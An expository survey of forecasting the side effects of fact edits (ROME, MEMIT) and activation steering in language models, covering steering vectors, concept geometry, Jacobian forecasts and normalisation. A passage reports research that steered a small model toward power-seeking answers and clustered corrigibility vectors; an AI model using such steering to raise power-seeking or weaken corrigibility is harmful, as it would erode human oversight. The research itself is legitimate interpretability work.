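# Predicting the effects of weight and activation edits in language models before making them

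## Weight edits, activation edits and what a forecast must say

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its computation depends on its weights, or parameters, which are set in training and stay the same from one text to the next, and on its activations, which are vectors it computes afresh for each text. A weight edit permanently changes some of the parameters, typically to replace one fact with another, so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, for example. An activation edit, usually called steering, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, for example to make its answers more cautious or shorter. Both kinds of edit take far less compute than retraining, but they tend to change more than intended, and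 researchers usually discover the other changes by making the edit and testing the model. A forecast is an attempt to predict those changes from the unedited model.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token position a transformer carries one long vector, the residual stream, from the bottom of the stack to the top. It begins as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, accordingly define it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. At layer l the update is

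hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attₗ + mlpₗ

where att is the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and mlp is the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

This additive form makes forecasting conceivable, because whatever an edit adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer receives it as part of its input. The effect on those layers' outputs is harder to predict, since attention and the MLP both contain non-linear steps. Elhage and colleagues also point out that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Different pieces of information therefore have to share directions (superposition), so an edit meant to change one can also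 change others that share its direction.

### Keys, values and the rank-one edit

An MLP multiplies its input x by a matrix W_in, applies a non-linear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W, giving Wσ(W_in x). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated this as a lookup table in which each neuron's weights in W_in are a key that matches certain inputs, and its weights in W are the value it returns. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or text ending in a time range. But a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so the output blends hundreds of values, and we should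 not expect to find a fact in a single entry.

Fact-editing methods therefore define keys and values differently. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the whole vector σ(W_in x) as the key k, and the whole vector Wk that the output matrix returns for it as the value. They chose to edit there because of a tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They ran the model on 1,000 factual statements with noise added to the subject's embedding, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

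Their editing method, ROME, has three steps. It obtains a key k* for the subject by averaging the keys at the subject's last token over a set of texts with random openings. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model produce the new answer, with a penalty on changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a". Finally it alters W so that k* returns v*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible in the least-squares sense. The solution is a rank-one edit, which adds one column vector u times one row vector a to the matrix. For any key k the edited matrix returns

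Wk + u(a·k)

where u is the gap between the new value and the old one, and a has a scale such that a·k* = 1. On a standard question set the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases. MEMIT, a successor that *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes, inserts many pairs at once and spreads the change over several layers.

### How a steering vector is built and added

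In its simplest form a steering vector is the difference between two activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced the recipe of running a pair of opposed prompts, such as one for love and one for hate, and subtracting one activation from the other at a chosen layer. A single pair gives a noisy result. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs:

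v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Both examples in each of their pairs used the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that showed the behaviour and the other with the letter that showed its opposite. Subtracting one example's activations from the other's therefore cancels most of what the question contributes. Pairing is convenient but not necessary, and many later studies take the mean activation on examples that show the behaviour and subtract the mean on examples that do not.

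Steering replaces h with h + αv at some layer, where α is the steering strength. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tried all layers, found the largest effect around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and saw the quality of free text fall when α grew large. Values of α are not comparable across studies because the vectors differ in length. Fan, Cheng and colleagues report in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) that vectors taken from a trained classifier needed roughly twenty times the α of difference-of-means vectors on two of their three models. The length of αv relative to the residual stream is a better basis for comparison.

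### How the two kinds of edit are related

Steering adds αv at every position where it applies. A rank-one edit also adds a fixed vector, u, but multiplies it by a·k, a number that depends on the input. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) likewise describe a rank-one update as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. Suppose u has length 3, and a·k is 1 for the edited subject, 0.2 for a related one, 0 for an unrelated one and −0.1 for a fourth. The weight edit adds a vector of length 3 for the first subject, 0.6 for the second and 0 for the third. For the fourth, it adds a vector of length 0.3 in the opposite direction. Steering with u at the same place adds a vector of length 3 for all four.

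A forecaster knows in advance how much steering will change the activations, and is uncertain only about how the later layers will process that change. For a weight edit, the forecaster must also find out how large a·k is on the inputs of interest.

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes has nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a low-rank change to the weights. They recorded what the change added to the activations at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and found that the added vectors nearly all lay along a single line. Adding that direction as a steering vector in early layers reproduced much of the fine-tuned behaviour, but with more variance and weaker generalisation.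 Meral and colleagues found something similar in six image generators, where fixed vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain from reinforcement learning. But they had to fit those vectors to the tuned model's output. The simple average of the activation changes recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain, so the average change may not be the direction that produces the effect.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives the correspondence for small changes only. It also shows that a shift applied before the MLP misses the contribution of any change to the MLP's output matrix, which a shift applied after the MLP can supply. Some activation edits convert exactly to weight edits. Replacing a matrix W with W − ddᵀW removes a unit direction d from what it writes, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) sets out. This is a rank-one edit with u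 = −d and a·k equal to the amount of d in Wk. A constant offset has no such equivalent, because a change to a matrix cannot add the same vector to its output for every input. A bias term could, but many models have none, and a bias acts at every position. Approximate conversions exist in both directions. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from LoRA updates, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into rank-one weight edits.

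### Three questions about an edit

Suppose an editor changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship in a model from American to Syrian, an example from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). One may ask whether the model will now answer "Syria" when asked about his citizenship, whether it will also give Arabic as his language, which should follow in this example, and what will happen to facts that should not change, such as his date of birth or the capital of France. Success on the edited fact is weak evidence of success on its consequences. Qin and colleagues note that editing methods typically exceed 90% on the fact itself but struggle to pass 50% on what follows from it.

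We also can't infer how much damage an edit will do from how well it propagates. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for five editing methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On average, 62.53% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and 64.74% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit propagated edits better than MEMIT (66.83% against 58.17%) but broke more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.19% against 65.85%). GLAME had the best propagation of the five and the least damage. The tested facts were close to the edit, so the damage rate shouldn't be applied to the model's knowledge in general.

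The same questions arise for steering, in a slightly different form. Fan and colleagues distinguish two ways the intended change can fail: under-steering, where the concept does not appear in the answer, and over-steering, where the answer no longer makes sense. The change often also needs to carry over to another format, since a vector built from multiple-choice letters is of little use unless it also works on free text. Steering can have side effects too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered about fifty behaviours in each of three models and measured 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect.

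Making the edits and testing the results can answer all of these questions, but it takes a lot of computation. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated answers per model, each scored on all 67 behaviours. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million answers to map 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a range of strengths on three small models. For weight edits, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of facts. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) assembled 11,427 facts in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*; editing each in turn and rechecking all the others would take about 130 million checks. A more serious problem is that testing only catches effects somebody thought to test for, and steering studies usually use a few hand-picked measures. Baser and colleagues illustrate the risk with an edit to a political fact that alters the model's answer about music. A forecast also needs a list of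 things to check, but a longer list adds much less computation, because their method takes one partial run of the unedited model per fact.

### Grades of forecast

Forecasts differ in what they require and in how far they can be trusted outside the cases that produced them. The strongest is an exact calculation from weights and activations. If an editor changes W in one layer, nothing before that layer changes, so a single run of the unedited model on a given text yields the key k, and the edit adds exactly u(a·k) to that MLP's output. The calculation is not exact for the edit's effects further on in the network. When an edit covers several layers, as MEMIT's does, the calculation is also inexact for the later edited layers, because the change in one layer alters the keys that reach the next.

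A first-order forecast carries the calculation through to the output by assuming that the slope there stays constant. If f is some output of interest, such as the logit of a particular answer, then

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α(∇f·v)

With a slope of 0.5 logits per unit of strength, a strength of 4 should add 2 logits, provided the model's response stays close to linear over that range. GradSim, a measure Qin and colleagues propose for weight edits, relies on the same linear approximation. It is the cosine between two gradients, one for the probability of the edited fact's original answer and one for the probability of a related fact's answer. A small step along one gradient changes the other probability in proportion to their dot product. But ROME does not take such a step, so GradSim is better read as an indicator of which facts will change together than as an estimate of how much they will change.

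Statistical predictors rely on an observed regularity instead of a derivation. Some researchers fit them to earlier edits whose results they know. Ong and colleagues use only unedited text, from which they learn how a change at one layer affects a later one and how to recognise each behaviour there. Baser and colleagues' score is the cosine between two facts' activations. It requires no fitting, but it is still statistical because the evidence that it tracks damage comes from past edits. The regularity behind any of these predictors may not hold for a new model, editing method or kind of fact.

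The last option is to start the edited run and stop early. Fan and colleagues generate up to six tokens with the steering vector in place, run the unsteered model over the same tokens, and give the differences to a classifier. When they used it to choose steering strengths, they reached about 98% of the success of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. This is not strictly a forecast, because it requires making the edit first, and it is unsuitable where even a short run carries a risk, but these limitations hardly matter when tuning a strength on a test machine.

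Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Spearman correlation compares the predicted ranking of effects with the measured one, and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the effect occurred gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither measures the size of an effect, and both depend heavily on which cases are tested. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found Spearman correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between a score read from the unedited model and the strength of steering, on concepts matched for number of answers and prompt format. On concepts that differed in those respects, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

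## Checking whether a concept is a single direction

Most forecasts about steering assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to one direction in the model's vector space. If the hypothesis holds for the contrast between English and French, for example, a vector measured on a few dozen sentences should represent the same contrast on every other input, and comparing two concepts only requires comparing their directions. If it does not hold, a forecast can be wrong regardless of how later layers respond.

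### Three senses of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The word-vector version is that the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", so all such differences lie in the same one-dimensional subspace. The measurement version is that a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates) can read the concept. The intervention version is that adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. A forecaster needs a conclusion about interventions, but usually has evidence about word differences or probes.

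The model's last step connects the three. It turns a text x into a final vector λ(x), holds a vector γ(y) for each word y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Let γ_W be the direction that the word differences for concept W share. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", then

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = c(λ·γ_W)

where c is a positive number that depends on the word pair. A direction of word differences is therefore automatically a probe. The converse is less safe, because a probe fitted to data also picks up whatever happens to correlate with the concept. If the French texts in the sample were mostly about men, a probe for French would partly read gender. Some directions that detect a concept well even steer backwards.

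By the same formula, adding a vector s to λ shifts the log-odds for any concept Z by c(s·γ_Z). So s changes W alone if s·γ_W is positive and s·γ_Z is zero for every concept Z that can vary independently of W. Park and colleagues call concepts that can vary independently of each other causally separable. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. The vector s need not be parallel to γ_W. Suppose γ_W = (2, 1), γ_Z = (2, −1) and c = 1. Adding the probe direction (2, 1) raises the log-odds of W by 5 and those of Z by 3, a side effect that can be calculated beforehand. Adding (0.5, 1) instead raises the log-odds of W by 2 and leaves those of Z unchanged.

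To get from one vector to the other, Park and colleagues introduce a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that fixes what counts as a right angle, and theirs is any rule under which separable concepts are perpendicular. They prove that such a rule converts each word direction into the matching steering vector, provided that the word differences for each concept really are parallel and that there are enough separable concepts for their directions to span the space. To estimate it they add an assumption: for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. This leads to

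⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The steering vector is then Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. In the example, a covariance matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere turns (2, 1) into exactly (0.5, 1). The assumptions do not determine the formula completely. They leave one free scale per dimension, and the paper sets all of these to 1 without a principle for doing so.

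The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair aligned with the average difference of the other pairs far more than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Steering worked as predicted in the cases shown. For example, after "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. But all of this concerns the final vector, just before the model chooses a word. Researchers mostly steer in the middle layers, where neither the theorems nor the covariance formula apply directly.

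### Why a cosine needs a choice of inner product

People often compare two concepts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, but training does not fix this number. If we multiply every word vector γ by an invertible matrix A and every final vector λ by the inverse transpose of A, all the products λ·γ stay the same. The model then makes identical predictions, even though the angles between word vectors can change. For example, if two concept directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosine is 0. If A adds the second coordinate to the first, the directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. A text with λ = (2, 3) now has λ = (2, 1), and its products with the two directions are still 2 and 3.

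Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which quantities stay the same under which changes of coordinates. Any invertible change preserves the number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans. Only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and principal components, and only rotations preserve lengths, including steering strengths. They also stress that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, although both are lists of d numbers. When the coordinates change, a steering vector changes as the activations do and a probe changes by the inverse transpose, so converting one into the other requires an inner product.

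The product of a probe with a steering vector is the same in all coordinates. So is the slope term ∇f·v in a first-order forecast, because a gradient transforms as a probe does. A cosine between two steering vectors may change with the coordinates. Within a single model the weights are fixed, so its cosines are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but hold that nobody should attribute such a fact to anything beyond that training run without showing that it recurs in others. A forecast about one model can therefore use a cosine if it has already predicted effects in that model.

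*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that under the causal inner product, perpendicular concepts turn up practically everywhere, even where they should not. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and rescaling by an inverse covariance can make them more so. A right angle under this inner product is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent, unless random or shuffled concepts give clearly larger cosines.

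### Days of the week

Some concepts need more than one direction under any inner product. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that do not split into simpler ones. They grouped similar directions from a sparse autoencoder, then checked whether some rotation makes each group's axes statistically independent and whether some projection is near zero for most examples, as happens when two features never occur together. On these checks, the groups for days, months and years, each arranged in a circle, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 candidates in GPT-2.

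To test whether models use the circles formed by their activations for days of the week, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in it with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The days lie in a plane, so their representation is linear in a broad sense, but no single direction captures it.

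A small calculation shows what this does to a steering vector. Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1, 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at 0 degrees. Monday is then (1, 0) and Tuesday (0.623, 0.782), so the Monday-to-Tuesday vector is (−0.377, 0.782). Friday is at (−0.901, −0.434). Adding the vector gives (−1.278, 0.348), at 165 degrees, and the nearest day is Thursday, at 154 degrees. A "next day" vector has moved Friday back a day. The same vector does this to the whole week:

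| Start | Angle after adding | Distance from centre | Nearest day | Intended day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 51° | 1.00 | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 81° | 1.58 | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 109° | 1.86 | Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | 136° | 1.76 | Thursday | Friday |
| Friday | 165° | 1.32 | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | 198° | 0.63 | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | 0° | 0.25 | Monday | Monday |

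Averaging over more examples gives a worse result. The seven next-day vectors sum to zero, so the difference-of-means recipe applied to all of them returns the zero vector. Rotating by 51.4 degrees within the plane works for every day, as does using a separate vector for each pair of start and target days.

### Steering along a curve

If the values of a concept lie on a curve, steering can move activations along the curve instead of in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, and another through the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations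 gave lower correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

They then moved activations from one value to another along both the curve and the straight line. Along the curve, probability passed through the neighbouring values in order, whereas along the straight line it jumped between values that are not neighbours. The straight line also gave outputs that were on average 2.8 times further from those of the unedited model. Both routes end at the same point, so an ordinary difference vector can still reach its target at full strength, but at partial strength it can leave the activation far from any value. On the ideal circle, for example, the point halfway from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, and no day lies there.

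Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the points on the curve between two days are mostly not meaningful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps between neighbouring days ranged from 44 to 60 degrees. Mentioning a time of day moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of equal size off the ring changed it by one to two hours. When they steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw appeared only with steering close to the output. A forecaster should therefore not expect half of a day's vector to have half the effect. Ages or colours may behave differently, since days are a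 discrete concept.

A model can represent a concept as a circle without calculating by moving around it. Llama 3.1 8B arranges months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it works out six months after August by ordinary addition, reaching 14, and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the successful interventions of Engels and colleagues, because those changed the day or month that went into the calculation. A forecast about the calculation itself, however, needs evidence beyond the shape of the activations.

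For behaviours such as power-seeking, the evidence for curvature is more mixed. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest path through the data with the straight-line distance for 500 random pairs of activations per concept, and often found ratios well above 1. But it measured the path in activation units and the straight line in the coordinates of a learned compression. A compression that halved all lengths would give a ratio of 2 even in a flat space. Measuring both distances in the same space avoids this problem. On the ideal circle, the ratio is then 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for days three apart.

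Their curved steering method raised the probability of power-seeking answers in a 1-billion-parameter Llama by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight vector. But the straight vector did much better for rudeness in free text on the same model, gaining 85.7 points out of 100 compared with 26.1 for the curved method. Curvature in the data is a reason for caution about using a single direction, but these results don't support replacing straight vectors everywhere.

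### Vectors that mix several concepts

A steering vector can also be a good direction without representing a single concept. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) collected activations from answers to biomedical questions and to general instructions, then took the difference between each medical activation and its nearest general one. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 16 directions, about four of which were active for each difference. They steered with each direction, had a language model describe the result, and kept the directions that were relevant, distinct and matched their descriptions.

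In one model, the medical vector split into separate directions for cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. To measure consistency, the researchers steered the model's answers to 128 unrelated instructions, had a language model name the main concept steering had added to each answer, and calculated how similar the names were. Across two models and two layers in each, the ordinary difference-of-means vector scored 0.14 to 0.21, while the separated directions averaged 0.33 to 0.46. Selection accounts for part of the gap, since random example differences also improved after the same filtering. On a second dataset, one ordinary vector scored 0.504, higher than the 0.438 average of its parts, because it happened to be about a single topic.

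The arithmetic of a first-order forecast still holds when a direction v mixes two concepts. If v = 0.6a + 0.5b, the predicted change in any output is 0.6 times the slope along a plus 0.5 times the slope along b. But the label for v can mislead. If v mixes medicine with mouse experiments and is labeled only "medical", someone relying on the label will not think to check whether the edit changes how much the model talks about mouse experiments.

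### Checks that need no steering

Stored activations from the unedited model are enough to test for most of these problems. One test takes the difference for each example, dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and computes its cosine with the average of the other differences, as Park and colleagues did for word pairs. Including the example itself in the average would inflate the cosine. Ten mutually perpendicular differences have no direction in common, yet each has a cosine of 0.32 with the average of all ten. Random pairs provide the baseline. The seven next-day vectors have an average pairwise cosine of −0.17, which rules out a common direction.

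High agreement can be an artefact of format. If every example of the behaviour ends in the letter A, the differences will be similar because of the letter. Low agreement may mean that the examples fall into groups, so it is worth clustering them and computing a vector for each cluster. Raval and colleagues did this for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and found that the cluster vectors were far from the overall vector. Even so, the single vector slightly outperformed their curved method on that concept in the same model, by 21 points to 17. Low agreement is therefore a warning that a single vector may fail, but how well it predicts failure has to be tested.

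Another check is how much variance remains after one direction. If v̂ is the average difference scaled to length 1, the share left over is

1 − Σ(dᵢ·v̂)² / Σ‖dᵢ‖²

If activation differences have equal length and each has a cosine of 0.7 with v̂, 51% of their variance lies outside that direction. For a concept with many values, one can average the activations for each value and find the principal components of the averages. If the averages lie on a straight line, one component accounts for all the variance. Seven days evenly spaced on a circle require two components, each accounting for 50% of the variance, and seven unordered categories at equal distances from one another require six, each accounting for about 17%.

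Leftover variance may be unrelated to the concept. Gupta and colleagues found that in sentences giving both a time and a day, the largest component encoded the time, and the ring of days lay in the next two. Matching the contexts can reduce unrelated variance. When they put all seven days into the same natural sentence and subtracted the average, the scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. Another check is whether extra dimensions improve the separation of held-out examples. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) found that one direction in the later layers separated literal from figurative uses of a noun, and that adding more dimensions lowered the held-out AUROC.

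The last check tests whether one direction works for all values of the concept. One can build the vector from some values, add it to the stored averages of the others, and see which average is nearest to each result. In the table of weekdays, the Monday-to-Tuesday vector passes this test for only two of the six other days. For ordered values such as ages, one can also compare straight-line distances between activations with distances between the model's unedited outputs. Nearby values are more informative in this comparison because Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, expect cosine similarity to reflect the distance between values only locally.

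Categories such as animals have no natural opposite to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the formal account to such categories, but a single vector may still cover only some members. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six many-valued concepts in four models. Methods that used several dimensions plus an offset, the average activation on examples of the concept, steered more reliably and reached more of the concept's values than single directions did. Much of the advantage came from the offset rather than the choice of dimensions. When one vector fails on part of a category, the edit may therefore be missing the category's average activation, which can be added by storing one more mean.

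## Checking how far later layers respond in proportion to an edit

Even if a concept is a single direction, adding that direction changes the output predictably only if later layers respond roughly in proportion to the change. If they do, doubling the steering strength should double the effect, and a slope measured on the unedited model would predict the result at any strength. Often their response levels off as the strength increases, stays small until the edit crosses a threshold, or partly cancels the edit. A forecaster can look for signs of most of these departures before editing.

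### The slope and its error

Suppose an edit adds αv to the residual stream h at one layer. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes, in which each entry gives the change in one output per unit of a very small change in one coordinate of h. With the logits o as the outputs, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the forecast as

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

For a single output f, such as the gap between two logits, Jv reduces to the slope ∇f·v. Taylor's theorem then gives the error:

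f(h + αv) − f(h) = α(∇f·v) + ½α²(vᵀHv) + remainder

The Hessian H measures how fast the slopes change, so vᵀHv is the curvature of the response along v. For small α, the remainder after the curvature term grows with the cube of the strength. With a slope of 0.5 logits per unit and a curvature of −0.1, a strength of 4 gives a forecast of 2 logits and a curvature term of −0.8. Doubling the strength to 8 doubles the forecast to 4 logits but quadruples the error from curvature to −3.2. For a weight edit, u(a·k) replaces αv at each position.

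For a model with a 128,000-token vocabulary and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the full Jacobian has about 524 million entries, and they differ from one text to the next. But a forecaster rarely needs all of them. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the slope of a single output with respect to the activations at every layer and position. Estimating each candidate vector's effect then takes one dot product. This saves compute only when there are many candidates. For one vector at one strength on one prompt, running the edited model forward once takes less compute.

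Calculating a Jacobian on some texts and reusing it on others would take even less compute. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyses a tool that does this by averaging the Jacobian over many tokens. How reliable this is depends on how similar the Jacobians are. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared their dominant directions on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle, where even prompts on the same subject scored only about 0.5. A reused Jacobian is therefore least reliable in the middle layers, where researchers mostly steer. Ong and colleagues avoid Jacobians by fitting a map between layers on unsteered text.

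Skifstad and colleagues also bound how errors build up across layers. Each layer adds an error of at most a constant times the squared size of the deviation reaching it, and the following layers then amplify or shrink that error. The bound held in their tests, but those tests used a controller that corrected the activations at every layer, which ordinary steering does not do.

### Normalisation and large edits

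Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP step and again before the logits. In a two-dimensional example, if h = (0, 10) and an edit adds a(1, 0), the first coordinate after rescaling to length 1 is exactly a/√(100 + a²). The forecast from the slope at a = 0 is a/10.

| a | Exact value | First-order forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 1.0 |
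| 30 | 0.949 | 3.0 |

The forecast is half a percent too high when the edit is a tenth as long as h, 41% too high when they are equally long, and more than three times the true value when the edit is three times as long as h. This ratio of lengths is the simplest available warning of such errors, and a forecaster can compute it from one unedited run.

The curvature at the starting point would not reveal the problem here. Adding a and adding −a have equal and opposite effects, so the a² term is exactly zero and the leading term of the error is a³/2000. This symmetry disappears if h is (5, 10) instead. For a = 10, the forecast is then 0.716, the curvature term is −0.429 and the true change is 0.385. The curvature term does reveal the problem in this case, but adding it to the forecast overcorrects, giving 0.286.

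For real models, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that normalisation keeps the combined response of the later layers bounded however large α becomes. The term αv keeps growing, so it eventually becomes much larger than everything else in the stream, and the logits after the final rescaling approach values that depend on v and hardly on the prompt. This is consistent with how strong steering affects text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of a personality trait rose at small strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also fitted curves of effect against strength and rejected a proportional response. A single slope can describe the rising part of such a curve but not where it peaks.

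"Local linearity" can also mean that a matrix reproduces the model's output for one input, which doesn't make the matrix reliable for predicting the effects of edits. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) builds such a matrix for each input, accurate to about one part in a million. The method stops gradients from flowing through some of the model's operations, in effect treating certain input-dependent factors as constants. In the example above, this would mean fixing the length at 10 and dividing by it. The resulting matrix correctly turns (0, 10) into (0, 1), but it also turns (0, 20) into (0, 2), when normalisation gives (0, 1) again. The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts that this edit doesn't change the output.

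### Tests with attribution patching

Most of the evidence on how accurate first-order forecasts are comes from attempts to find which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same change by multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla involves 2.7 billion neuron activations. Measuring the exact effect of patching each one would take a separate forward pass, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

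Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of large effect that attribution patching missed. One involves saturated attention. An attention head turns scores into weights between 0 and 1, and when a weight is close to either end, its slope with respect to the score is nearly zero. Suppose a score sits 6 units below its only competitor, which gives a weight of 0.0025, and the edit raises the score by 8. Extrapolating from the slope gives an increase of 0.02 in the weight, but the true increase is 0.88. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that, which for all heads together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Before an edit, the warning sign is attention weights near 0 or 1 in heads whose scores the edit would move by several units.

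The other kind arises when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Their remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This loses the sign of the effect and takes an extra backward pass per layer. To check for the problem, it is enough to see whether blocking the gradient through one layer sharply changes the estimate.

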